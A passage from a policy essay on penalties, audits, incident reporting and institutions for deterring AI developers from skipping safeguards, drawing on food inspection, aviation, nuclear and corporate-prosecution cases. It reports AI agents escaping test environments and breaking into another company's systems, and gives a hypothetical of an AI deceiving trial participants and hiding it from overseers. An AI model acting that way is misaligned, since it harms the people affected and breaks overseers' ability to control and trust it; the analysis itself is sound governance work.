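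Developers would also learn the risk of a penalty more accurately from experience. A developer that skipped its safeguard for ten years would have about a one-in-1,000 chance of never paying a penalty, compared with a 95% chance when only disasters are penalized. The experiments that favour frequent small fines are consistent with this. If every developer complies, nobody pays, but the inspector's yearly visit still reminds them of the threat.

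All this depends on an inspector who can recognize a missing safeguard and has a reason to look for one.

### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois will be the first state to require such checks. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The laws in California and New York are otherwise similar but do not require an audit, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reports.

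The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether it has published and followed a safety framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents, but it can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state attorney general.

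The fines are far too small to deter the developer in the running example. The Illinois General Assembly capped them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so the auditor would have to find about 167 violations a year to cancel out the $500 million saving. The audits may matter more for the evidence they give to customers, journalists and attorneys general enforcing other laws.

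The developer also writes the framework that the auditor checks. If the developer never promised a safeguard, skipping it may not count as a violation. The developer can revise the framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Letting developers write their own frameworks means the state doesn't need to know which safeguards matter, but it gives developers a reason to promise less.

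California has regulated auditors without requiring developers to hire them. One new law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public registry of auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from checking compliance with the state's AI laws. Auditors may not review their own work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a responsible job at the developer in the area being audited. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from working for the developer for a year after the audit. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so an auditor can still hope that a lenient report will lead to a job afterward.

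The other California law lets the state designate expert organizations to assess AI risks. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary. A developer that hires one of these organizations may gain a legal advantage if somebody later sues over harm, because the audit is relevant but not conclusive, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). But that advantage matters only in such a lawsuit, so for the most serious failures it comes up as rarely as the failures do.

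### Paying auditors to keep looking

When an auditor finds nothing, the company may be safe, or the auditor may not have looked very hard. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, study how a government could pay private auditors to audit well. In their main example, a good auditor spends one unit more than a poor one and has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while a poor auditor has no chance. Companies can see how good their auditor is before they decide whether to develop AI safely.

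The government can offer the auditor 1.2 per company in two ways. A bounty pays the auditor only for catching an unsafe company. A "vigilant incentive" pays every auditor, but the government takes the money back if it finds that the auditor missed unsafe conduct. The table shows what the auditor earns.

| How companies behave | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Vigilant, good auditor | Vigilant, poor auditor |
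|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The bounty fails because good auditing removes the unsafe conduct that makes it profitable. Raising the bounty above 1.67 would make good auditing profitable while companies were unsafe. But companies would respond by becoming safe, and auditors with nobody to catch would stop spending money on detection. The companies could then return to unsafe development.

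The vigilant incentive pays auditors for deterring unsafe development. When companies are safe only under a good auditor, that auditor earns 0.2 and a poor one earns nothing, so any payment above good auditing's extra cost of 1 is enough to encourage it. The incentive is less effective when companies would be safe anyway, because a poor auditor then earns more than a good one. Auditors can become complacent, and unsafe development can return. In the simulations, many but not all auditors invested in good detection where it would help.

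Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the government must monitor AI companies itself to know what an auditor has missed, but their formula assumes that it always finds out. If it discovers only a share m of the misses, a poor auditor keeps its payment the rest of the time, and a good auditor does better only if the payment exceeds 1/m times the extra cost of good auditing. At a 10% discovery rate, the payment must be more than ten times that extra cost. If only a serious failure could expose a careless auditor, and the chance of one were 1% a year, the payment would have to be more than 100 times the extra cost. Auditors would then be hard to deter for the same reason as developers, because penalties would be rare.

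Neither state has adopted vigilant incentives. California comes closest because it can remove an auditor from its registry for breaking the rules, and the auditor would then lose its future fees. An Illinois developer chooses its own auditor and can replace a strict one the next year. The ban on linking pay to results stops the developer from buying a clean report, but the developer can still rehire an auditor that tends to write them.

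### When the developer knows the inspector is coming

Illinois audits cannot be a surprise, because the developer hires the auditor. Makofske (2024), in *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, measured the effect of advance notice on food inspections. During the pandemic, Maricopa County in Arizona began inspecting the kitchens of hospitals, nursing homes and similar places by video call, which it had to schedule in advance. It continued to visit most other food businesses unannounced.

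Inspectors can miss things on video that they would see in person. To separate this from the effect of advance notice, Makofske first looked at five kinds of violation, such as food stored at the wrong temperature, that kitchens had to test for in front of the inspector even on video. Inspectors found 53% fewer of these violations in the scheduled inspections, and the drop disappeared when unannounced visits returned. Kitchens had apparently been correcting problems just before the call.

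Kitchens had also become less careful during the video inspections. Those inspections found 39% fewer violations of all kinds, but the first unannounced visit afterwards found 25% more than before the pandemic. By the second unannounced visit, violations weighted by severity were close to their old level. So inspections do deter violations, and kitchens adjusted quickly when they thought the chance of getting caught had changed.

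If advance notice reduced detection by 53% in the running example, the inspector would catch a missing safeguard 23.5% of the time, and the fine would have to rise to about $2.1 billion. The effect on an AI audit could be larger or smaller. A developer can turn on a monitoring system the day before an auditor arrives, but it cannot easily make up a year of skipped tests. Auditors who examine dated logs from the whole year would therefore be harder to fool than auditors who check only what is running that day.

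Evaluators who work inside the developer avoid the problem of scheduled visits. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei had gone further in June, calling for compulsory outside testing and a government agency with the power to block dangerous models. Such an agency could stop a developer from going ahead with a dangerous model as well as deter it from trying.

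The September pledges are voluntary, so the main penalty for ignoring an embedded evaluator is loss of reputation. That could be enough if evaluators can publish what they find. In the repeated game between a firm and its customers, a reputation had to be worth more than $5 billion a year to deter a developer from omitting a safeguard if only a serious failure could reveal the omission. If evaluators revealed it to customers half the time, a reputation worth just over $100 million a year would be enough. Evaluators may add very little if they need the developer's permission to publish. After a few years in its offices, they may also come to see its habits as normal, as NASA's managers did with foam.

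### Checking the wrong things

Even a vigilant inspector who arrives unannounced can check the wrong safeguard. The calculation for the $1 billion fine assumes that everyone knows which safeguard reduces the risk by 1% a year. If inspectors check one that makes little difference, a developer may pay for that one and skimp on the one that matters.

Industries with long safety records have learned from many accidents which practices matter, but frontier AI has no such record. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil goes further and argues that no rules short of a ban on development could make arbitrarily capable AI safe. He thinks regulation is good at spreading established practices but bad at getting companies to search for better ones. He proposes penalizing small failures instead and letting developers work out how to prevent them.

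An inspector can notice that a developer tested its agents without the protections it uses for released models, as California alleges OpenAI did, even if the inspector doesn't know how to make every future model safe. Inspection is most useful for known precautions that developers are tempted to skip, and least useful for dangers that nobody has identified.

### Weil's damages for near misses

Courts cannot collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or destroys the legal system. Weil calls the risk of such a catastrophe uninsurable. He wants courts to charge for that risk earlier, when a system causes minor harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused far more. The victims would receive compensation for their losses, plus punitive damages to reflect the catastrophe that did not happen.

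In his example, an AI system runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces some participants and hides this from its overseers. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would get $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages.

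Weil gives the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

- S is the plaintiff's punitive damages (not the total penalty S in Becker's condition).
- N is the expected harm from uninsurable catastrophes.
- C_P is the harm to this plaintiff, and C_T is the total expected harm of the kind that courts can make the developer pay for.
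- E_P measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury also reduce the uninsurable risk. If halving the expected injury halves the risk, E_P is 1. If it reduces the risk by only 10%, E_P is 0.2.
- E_A is the average of that measure across all the harm in C_T.

In the drug trial, C_P / C_T is 1/100 and every participant suffered from the same deception, so E_P / E_A is 1 and the formula gives each participant $20 million. Suppose instead that the system deceived half of the participants and harmed the others through ordinary dosing errors. Let E_P be 1 for deception and 0.2 for dosing errors, so the average is 0.6. Each deceived participant would get about $33 million, and each of the others about $7 million. The total would still be $2 billion, but most of it would go to the participants harmed by the kind of failure that could lead to a catastrophe.

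The scheme works only if the precautions that prevent the small harm also reduce the uninsurable risk. Otherwise, the developer will pay for precautions that leave the catastrophe just as likely. A developer gets no credit under the formula for reducing small harms alone, unless it eliminates them completely. It then never faces a plaintiff and so pays nothing, however dangerous its system remains.

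### What near-miss damages would cost the developer

Suppose a serious failure in the running example would cause $80 billion of harm, all of it uninsurable because the developer has only $50 billion. Skipping the safeguard for a year then creates $800 million of expected harm. Suppose also that skipping it causes a near miss in half of all years, and that the victims always win in court.

Total punitive damages of $1.6 billion per near miss would make the developer expect to pay $800 million a year, more than the $500 million it saves. The formula gives $1.6 billion if C_T is the harm expected when the developer made its decision, which is how Weil defines it. But he also suggests in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that courts could estimate C_T from the harm the system has actually done. That would reduce the award to $800 million per near miss,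 or $400 million a year on average, and skipping would be profitable again.

The rarer near misses are, the larger the award has to be. If skipping caused a near miss in only 1% of years, the damages would be $80 billion, but the developer could pay only $50 billion and would break even by skipping. Weil concedes that his scheme works poorly if developers and their insurers expect these "warning shots" to be rare, though he sees no strong reason to think they will be. He would also require developers to carry more insurance the more dangerous their models' capabilities were. A developer would then pay for the risk as soon as it released a model, if the insurer took the risk more seriously than the developer did.

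American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could rarely prove in AI cases. Courts are also reluctant to award punitive damages many times larger than the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards far above a single-digit multiple of compensation would satisfy the constitutional right to due process. The multiple in the drug trial is 200. At a multiple of nine, the participants would share $90 million in punitive damages instead of $2 billion.

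Weil notes that state courts or legislatures can drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. He prefers legislation because developers must expect the damages before they make their decisions, and courts could take years to establish a new rule. But a legislature could not remove the constitutional limit.

Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil replies that any policy to reduce AI risk needs such an estimate, and that a jury at least has evidence from an actual failure. That evidence helps less than it seems to, because Weil defines N in the formula as the risk a reasonable person would have estimated when the developer made its decision. The jury should therefore not raise its estimate just because something went wrong, though the failure can still show experts which routes to catastrophe to investigate.

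### Whether the 2026 incidents meet the condition

The July break-in at Hugging Face looks like a fairly good case for near-miss damages. Hugging Face could sue as the victim, and its losses were presumably small enough for OpenAI to pay. Secure test environments and better monitoring would have made the break-in less likely, and should also help contain a more capable system that tried to escape. E_P could therefore be fairly high for this kind of failure.

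The penalty would be lower if OpenAI could prevent a repeat with a narrower fix. For example, removing internet access from one type of cybersecurity test might stop the same attack without making it harder for a deployed model to deceive its overseers. The break-in is also weak evidence about some other catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. A court should therefore count only the part of the uninsurable risk that better containment and monitoring would reduce, and nobody has yet published a credible estimate of that part.

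OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This helps Weil's scheme in one respect, because near misses that frequent are hard for decision-makers to ignore. But an incident that hurts nobody outside the company produces no plaintiff and no damages, and many of these incidents may have been of that kind. The state could still fine the company for them, since a fine needs no victim, but it would first have to find out that they had happened.

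### Punishing incidents without driving them underground

People can learn from a near miss only if they hear about it. In late 1974, an airliner descended too early on its approach to an airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. If the first airline had expected a fine for telling others, it would have had even more reason to keep quiet.

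*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that an authority can encourage offenders to report themselves without weakening deterrence. Suppose it catches 20% of offenders and fines them $80 million each. An offender who keeps quiet then faces an expected fine of $16 million, so a risk-neutral offender will report if the fine for those who report is slightly lower, such as $15 million. The expected cost of offending hardly changes, and the authority saves the expense of investigating those who come forward.

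Suppose that skipping the safeguard causes 40 additional incidents a year, and that the authority would discover 20% of any incidents the developer concealed. The table compares three policies.

| Policy | Fine if reported | Fine if concealed and discovered | Cheaper choice | Expected cost of 40 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fine either way | $15 million | $15 million | Conceal | $120 million |
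| Higher fine for concealment | $15 million | $80 million | Report | $600 million |
| Immunity for reports | None | $80 million | Report | None |

Only the higher fine for concealment both leads the developer to report incidents and costs it more than the $500 million it saves by skipping the safeguard. Immunity also leads the developer to report incidents, but it removes the reason to prevent them unless the authority has some other penalty for skipping the safeguard.

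Reporting can also cost a developer more than the fine, because the authorities can use its disclosures against it, as California has with OpenAI's. If each report brought another $5 million in lawsuits and lost business, the developer in the table would pay $20 million for reporting and expect to pay only $16 million for concealing. The concealment fine would then have to exceed $100 million to make reporting the less expensive choice.

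The actual fines are much lower. The Illinois law and California's SB 53 both require developers to report critical safety incidents, and the Illinois deadline is normally 72 hours. The maximum Illinois fine for a repeated failure to report is $3 million. If the chance of discovery is 20%, the expected fine is at most $600,000, so a developer saves money by concealing an incident whenever reporting it would cost more than that. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, or if it involves a much larger catastrophe or certain kinds of deception by the model, so the July break-in might not have qualified.

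Kaplow and Shavell assume in their model that offenders know what they have done. OpenAI says it didn't know it had lost control in July until Hugging Face told it. If a developer must pay $15 million for each incident it reports, it has a reason to monitor its agents less closely, since it cannot report or knowingly conceal an incident it never noticed. The authority could reduce this problem by charging the higher fine for any incident that reasonable monitoring would have detected.

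### The aviation compromise

The 1974 crash led the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to look for a better way to collect warnings. Pilots were unlikely to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf since 1976. NASA removes names before sharing a report, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

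A pilot who files a report within ten days of a violation can also avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of the violation from another source. The FAA can still record that the violation occurred. The immunity has several limits:

- The violation must have been inadvertent.
- It must not have involved a crime or an accident, or shown that the pilot was unfit to fly.
- The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

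These limits preserve much of the deterrent. A pilot who breaks a rule on purpose gets no protection, and one who makes repeated mistakes soon loses it. Because pilots are on the plane, they also have a strong reason to avoid accidents whatever the FAA does.

AI developers would need different terms. A company that tests thousands of agents will have more incidents than a single pilot, so if one recorded violation withdrew immunity for five years, the company would soon have no reason to report. But the distinction between mistakes and deliberate violations would work well for AI too. An authority could waive the fine when an agent escapes despite proper safeguards, and still impose the $1 billion inspection fine on a developer that chose to skip them. That developer would then be tempted to hide the escape too, so the higher penalty for concealment would still be needed.

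Who receives the reports also matters. NASA cannot punish the pilots who report to it, but the Illinois Act requires developers to send each incident report to the attorney general, the only official who can sue them under the Act, and reporting does not reduce their penalty. The Illinois General Assembly did exempt the reports from public records requests, and from 2029 a state agency will publish anonymized summaries of them.

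## Institutions that preserve the lesson of a past penalty

By 2040, most of the people who remember a penalty from 2030 will no longer be making a developer's decisions. The penalty can still affect those decisions if someone has kept a record of it and has the power and a reason to act on that record.

| Arrangement | What preserves the lesson | Who must act on it | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
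| Rules that count past violations | Official records | Inspectors, prosecutors and judges | Five to ten years |
| Court supervision | A sentence or a suspended charge | A judge or prosecutors | Three to five years |
| An industry body with an insurer | Shared reports and repeated inspections | Other companies and the insurer | As long as members take part |
| Independent investigation | Published findings and recommendations | Whoever receives each recommendation | No fixed limit |
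| Money held at risk | Deferred pay and insurance premiums | Company boards and insurers | Three to ten years |

### Rules that count past violations

New York's RAISE Act triples the maximum fine after a first violation. A regulator can also inspect past offenders more often. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington modelled a regulator that divides firms into a good group, which it inspects rarely and fines lightly, and a bad group, which it inspects often and fines heavily. If it catches a firm in the good group breaking the rules, it moves that firm to the bad group. A firm in the bad group that passes an inspection has some chance of moving back.

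This can make firms comply even when the expected fine is smaller than the cost of compliance. Suppose an inspector checks the developer in the running example in 20% of years while it is in the good group, and in 50% of years while it is in the bad group. The fine for a missing safeguard is $125 million in the good group and $750 million in the bad group. In the bad group, the expected fine is

0.5 × $750 million = $375 million

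a year, which is less than the $500 million saving. But suppose a developer that passes an inspection in the bad group has a 90% chance of leaving it. Using the safeguard for a year then brings a 45% chance of returning to the good group, where skipping costs only $25 million a year in expected fines. If money next year is worth 90% as much as money now, that chance is worth about $281 million, even allowing for the risk of another transfer. The net cost of using the safeguard falls to $219 million, so the developer uses it.

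However, the developer's reward for complying is release into the good group, where it can skip the safeguard. In the long run, it would do so in 69% of years. The regulator could make the bad group harder to leave, but if the chance of release fell below about 22%, the developer would give up and skip the safeguard in the bad group too. Even at 22%, it would skip the safeguard in 36% of years. A regulator might accept this for ordinary pollution, where every clean year reduces the damage, but for an AI developer it would leave an avoidable catastrophic risk of at least 0.36% a year.

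Cason and Gangadharan, in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model on 114 American students. In the version with the same proportions as the example above, the model predicted that students would always violate the rule in the good group and never in the bad group. They violated it 89% and 37% of the time. When the chance of release fell from 90% to 10%, the model predicted that they would always violate the rule in the bad group too, but the rate rose only to 49%. The students responded in the predicted direction, but much less sharply. Cason and Gangadharan attribute this to ordinary errors, which were more common when they cost less, and found no sign that risk aversion explained it.

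Real regulators may have shorter memories than the regulator in Harrington's model. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study of American pulp and paper mills in which a violation led to more frequent inspections for only one or two quarters. They also describe a model with a third group, for habitual offenders, that no firm can leave. The threat of being put in that group greatly reduces violations, but if inspectors sometimes blame innocent firms, every firm eventually ends up there. Such mistakes are likely in AI, where inspectors are still learning what a good safeguard looks like.

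For AI, checking a violator's past conduct may work better than checking its later conduct. In a tax experiment that Cason and Gangadharan describe, people complied more when an auditor who caught them then checked their earlier returns than when the auditor checked later ones. Regulators usually cannot do this for pollution, because nobody can measure last year's emissions today. But an AI developer can keep dated logs of its tests, so an inspector who found one missing safeguard could check several years of logs.

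American judges already take a company's history into account. The federal sentencing guidelines for organizations give a convicted company a culpability score, which starts at five points. An earlier conviction for similar misconduct adds two points if it came less than five years before the new offence, and one point if less than ten. For a company that would otherwise score five, the extra two raise the recommended range of fines by 40%.

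But the guidelines leave out much of a company's history. A guilty plea counts as a prior criminal case, but an agreement to defer prosecution does not. If a company's divisions have separate management and accounts, only the record of the division at fault counts. An accident like the one at BP's Texas City refinery might therefore add nothing to the fine for a later offshore offence.

In 2022 the Justice Department also told prosecutors to give less weight to criminal cases that ended more than ten years before the new misconduct began, and to civil or regulatory cases that ended more than five years before it. Discounting old cases is reasonable for a company with new owners and staff, but it makes the rule nearly useless for rare failures. The developer in the running example has only a 5% chance of a second penalty for the missing safeguard within ten years of the first.

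Agencies also leave fewer records when they bring fewer cases. *Building Better Compliance*, a response to research by Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin, cites their finding that American agencies have pursued fewer companies since the early 2000s while collecting larger fines. A history rule for AI would have to count failed inspections and near misses, because major penalties will rarely be recent enough. It would also need a broad definition of similar conduct. Otherwise a developer could argue in 2032 that a model deceiving its overseers was unrelated to agents escaping from a test in 2026.

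### Probation after San Bruno

In September 2010 a gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), northern California's main utility, exploded in San Bruno and killed eight people. A federal jury later convicted the company of breaking pipeline safety law and obstructing the investigation. In January 2017 the judge imposed the maximum criminal fine, which was only $3 million, but also put PG&E on probation for five years and made it pay for an independent monitor.

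Less than two years later, a worn hook broke on a PG&E power line that was nearly a century old. The break started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise. The company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

PG&E had hardly forgotten the San Bruno explosion, since a court was supervising the company because of it. But the monitor had concentrated at first on the gas business, which had caused the explosion, so the supervision preserved the lesson there and not in the electricity business, where the fire started.

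Court supervision had one advantage over a written rule. William Alsup, the judge who had taken over the case, could add conditions without a new trial. After the fire he ordered PG&E to meet its obligations to clear trees near power lines and barred it from paying dividends until it did. His authority ended in January 2022 because federal law limits probation for a felony to five years. In his final report he called PG&E a "continuing menace to California" and counted at least 31 wildfires that it had started while on probation, which killed 113 people. Probation plainly did not make the company safe, although drought made those fires worse and nobody knows how many there would have been without the probation.

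### Boeing's suspended charge

In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a criminal charge and promise to drop it if the company meets certain conditions for a few years. The suspended charge is supposed to keep the company's attention on what it did.

Boeing signed such an agreement in January 2021, after two crashes of its 737 Max airliner killed 346 people. The Justice Department had charged it with misleading regulators about a flight-control system linked to the crashes. The agreement did not require an independent monitor, although Ford and Hess (2009) list Boeing among the companies where federal agencies had previously placed one.

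On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel came off a 737 Max in flight. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), by a lawyer for the victims' families, recounts that in May 2024 the Justice Department decided Boeing had breached the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the terms.

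After a change of administration, prosecutors dropped their demand for a guilty plea in May 2025. Under the new deal, Boeing would pay a $243.6 million fine and another $444.5 million to the victims' families, and spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). O'Connor thought the deal failed to secure the accountability needed to protect passengers, but he concluded he had no power to block it and dismissed the charge in November. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). The court declined to rehear the case in May, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

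The weakness was that only prosecutors could act on the suspended charge, not that anyone had forgotten the crashes. Prosecutors had a respectable reason not to act, since a jury might have acquitted Boeing. Breaching the agreement still cost the company about $1.1 billion, but it did not lead to a conviction, as it was supposed to. A developer offered a similar agreement would have to guess who would be running the Justice Department when the agreement expired.

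### What happens after supervision ends

In a working paper, Shirley (2023) compared companies' conduct after agreements of this kind with their conduct after guilty pleas, starting from 212 federal settlements with American public companies between 2001 and 2018. Companies that had signed agreements were less likely to face another federal prosecution or action over their accounts, and she found no similar improvement after guilty pleas. But the companies that had signed agreements were more likely to violate other federal, state and local regulations than those that had pleaded guilty.

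The agreements usually require changes to compliance programmes and boards, which may do more to prevent bribery and false accounting than to prevent everyday violations. But prosecutors do not publish their reasons for offering an agreement, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Prosecutors also decide whether to charge a company again, and may be reluctant to admit that an earlier agreement failed. Shirley therefore treats her results as associations, not effects of the agreements.

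The lawyers Warin and Diamant write that a monitor "stands in the way of forgetting the past". *Out of Site, Out of Mind* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) found 18% to 25% fewer violations while a monitor was at the company, but the improvement did not last after the monitor left, which suggests that companies soon start to forget again, or at least relax.

Institutions may also lose a monitor's knowledge when the monitor leaves. One former monitor told the Daily Journal that companies fought to keep his reports confidential because shareholders might use them in lawsuits. When reports are confidential, the next monitor, the regulator and rival companies cannot learn from them. A court could require an AI developer's monitor to publish a version without trade secrets or details of security weaknesses.

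### OpenAI's commitments to California

In October 2025, OpenAI made a series of safety and governance commitments to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who agreed in return not to object to its restructuring. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the commitments have no end date and lapse only if both sides agree in writing, so they could outlast any of these arrangements. A later attorney general could use them to preserve the lessons of a penalty, although they did not follow one.

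OpenAI's commitments give a safety committee of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation the power to halt a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Directors of the business may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. Senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the business must report publicly on its mission at least once a year. The Foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain changes, such as a change of control. Delaware obtained parallel commitments, including advance notice of significant governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

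The memorandum sets no fine for a breach and does not provide for a monitor. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review major transactions. If OpenAI broke a commitment, the state would have to sue in San Francisco and ask a judge to decide on a remedy. California sued OpenAI there in November 2026 for unfair competition and public nuisance, not for breach of the memorandum.

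Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified that it had formally asked for delays to two model releases and met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026). But the advocacy group found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time, had any dedicated staff to help it oversee the company. The group also could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes that led to the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and advised that stopping it was not required.

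A power to halt releases does little about a danger that arises before release, as one did in July. The memorandum also lets the committee oversee how OpenAI develops its models, but the committee needs to hear about incidents to do that. Bonta's office could use the quarterly meetings to ask what the committee had learned from each loss of control, and keep a record of the answers for his successors.

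OpenAI has met at least one deadline. It had a year to appoint a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board, and it chose the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with about six weeks left. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the first year, calls this the bare minimum because nine of the 11 directors still sit on both boards.

### The nuclear operators' institute

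In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but realized their mistake in time. No warning about the incident reached the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 they made the same mistake after a similar valve stuck open, and about half of the reactor core melted.

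American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. It collects reports of faults from every plant and warns the others about the important ones. About every two years, it also sends a team to inspect each plant, partly to check whether managers have acted on earlier warnings. The inspectors include engineers on loan from other utilities. INPO grades each plant and shares the results privately with the industry's chief executives.

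Utilities have financial reasons to take INPO seriously. Their mutual insurer requires membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. If an accident costs more than the private liability insurance covers, federal law can also make every operator contribute more than $150 million per reactor. This arrangement resembles Friedman's plan for sharing an AI developer's unpaid damages, but also includes an organization that lets companies see whether their rivals are careful.

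Emergency reactor shutdowns fell from about seven a year at the average American plant in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably deserves some credit, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so the effects are hard to separate.

INPO has sometimes needed the regulator's help. It had criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Commission closed the plant because operators were sleeping on duty, which made INPO's criticism expensive to ignore. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's top executives left.

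Industry inspectors can also share the industry's blind spots. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to contain the pressure. The corrosion had been developing for years, but neither INPO nor the Commission had caught it.

AI developers would find an organization like INPO harder to run. The utilities that founded INPO mostly had local monopolies, so they lost little by showing each other their mistakes, but frontier developers compete for the same customers and staff. A warning about one AI model may also be out of date within a year, while a warning about a valve can remain useful for a reactor's forty-year life.

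But developers share some immediate problems. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained access to other organizations' systems after their developers accidentally tested them without proper isolation. A shared body could have warned every developer within days of the first such escape, then inspected whether each had fixed the same flaw. It would need the backing of an insurer or a regulator so that developers could not leave after a bad grade.

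### Accident investigators and unread lessons

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents but cannot fine anyone or change a rule. It addresses each recommendation to a particular agency or company, records the reply and tracks whether the recipient has acted. The transportation secretary must reply within 90 days. By the NTSB's count, recipients have adopted about four in five of its recommendations.

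An institution can preserve a lesson for decades without making anyone act on it. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the NTSB recommended automatic controls to stop a train when its driver missed a signal. Congress did not require them until 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and railways did not finish installing them until the end of 2020.

NASA's Lessons Learned Information System lacked even this follow-up. The agency, which had lost two space shuttles, built a searchable database of past mistakes and told project managers to use it. In 2012 NASA's inspector general reported that managers rarely consulted it or added to it. Unlike at the NTSB, no particular person had to answer for ignoring an entry, and that difference probably mattered most.

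An AI accident board could follow the NTSB's example by sending each recommendation to every frontier developer, with a public deadline for a reply. It could also borrow the American rule that keeps NTSB accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. Developers would then be less afraid that what they told investigators would cost them money in court, though victims could still use other evidence. The embedded assessors that OpenAI took on in November 2026 could supply some of the findings, because OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the company's arrangements with them cover publication.

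Turning findings into standards that stay current is harder. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out when the company considers a model safe to release and includes a promise to review the framework at least once a year. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not updated it for 17 months. OpenAI had left the safeguards for critically dangerous models to a later update, but it designated its Astra model as critical in cyber capabilities before making that update. It promised a revision in August, after the Hugging Face incident.

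Standards could instead take effect when models reach certain capability thresholds. OpenAI proposed this on 30 November, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first test would focus on whether people could still monitor the models. A requirement like that could outlast any particular monitoring tool. But the proposal has no legal force, and developers would first have to agree on how to measure capability.

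### Pay and premiums that stay at risk

Deferred pay can penalize executives who have left a company, which fines on the company cannot do. If the company holds back part of an executive's bonus for years, and can cancel it or claw it back after a failure, she still has something to lose once she has moved to another job.

Regulators can also deliberately relax a rule that preserves the memory of a crisis. After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators made banks defer part of their most senior managers' bonuses for at least seven years. Banks also had to be able to reclaim bonuses for seven years after awarding them, or ten if an investigation was under way. In October 2025 the regulators cut the minimum deferral to four years, partly to make British banks more competitive.

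Suppose an executive at the developer in the running example earns $10 million a year and the company defers half of it for ten years. She eventually has $50 million at risk. If she loses all of it after any serious failure, skipping the safeguard costs her an expected

0.01 × $50 million = $500,000

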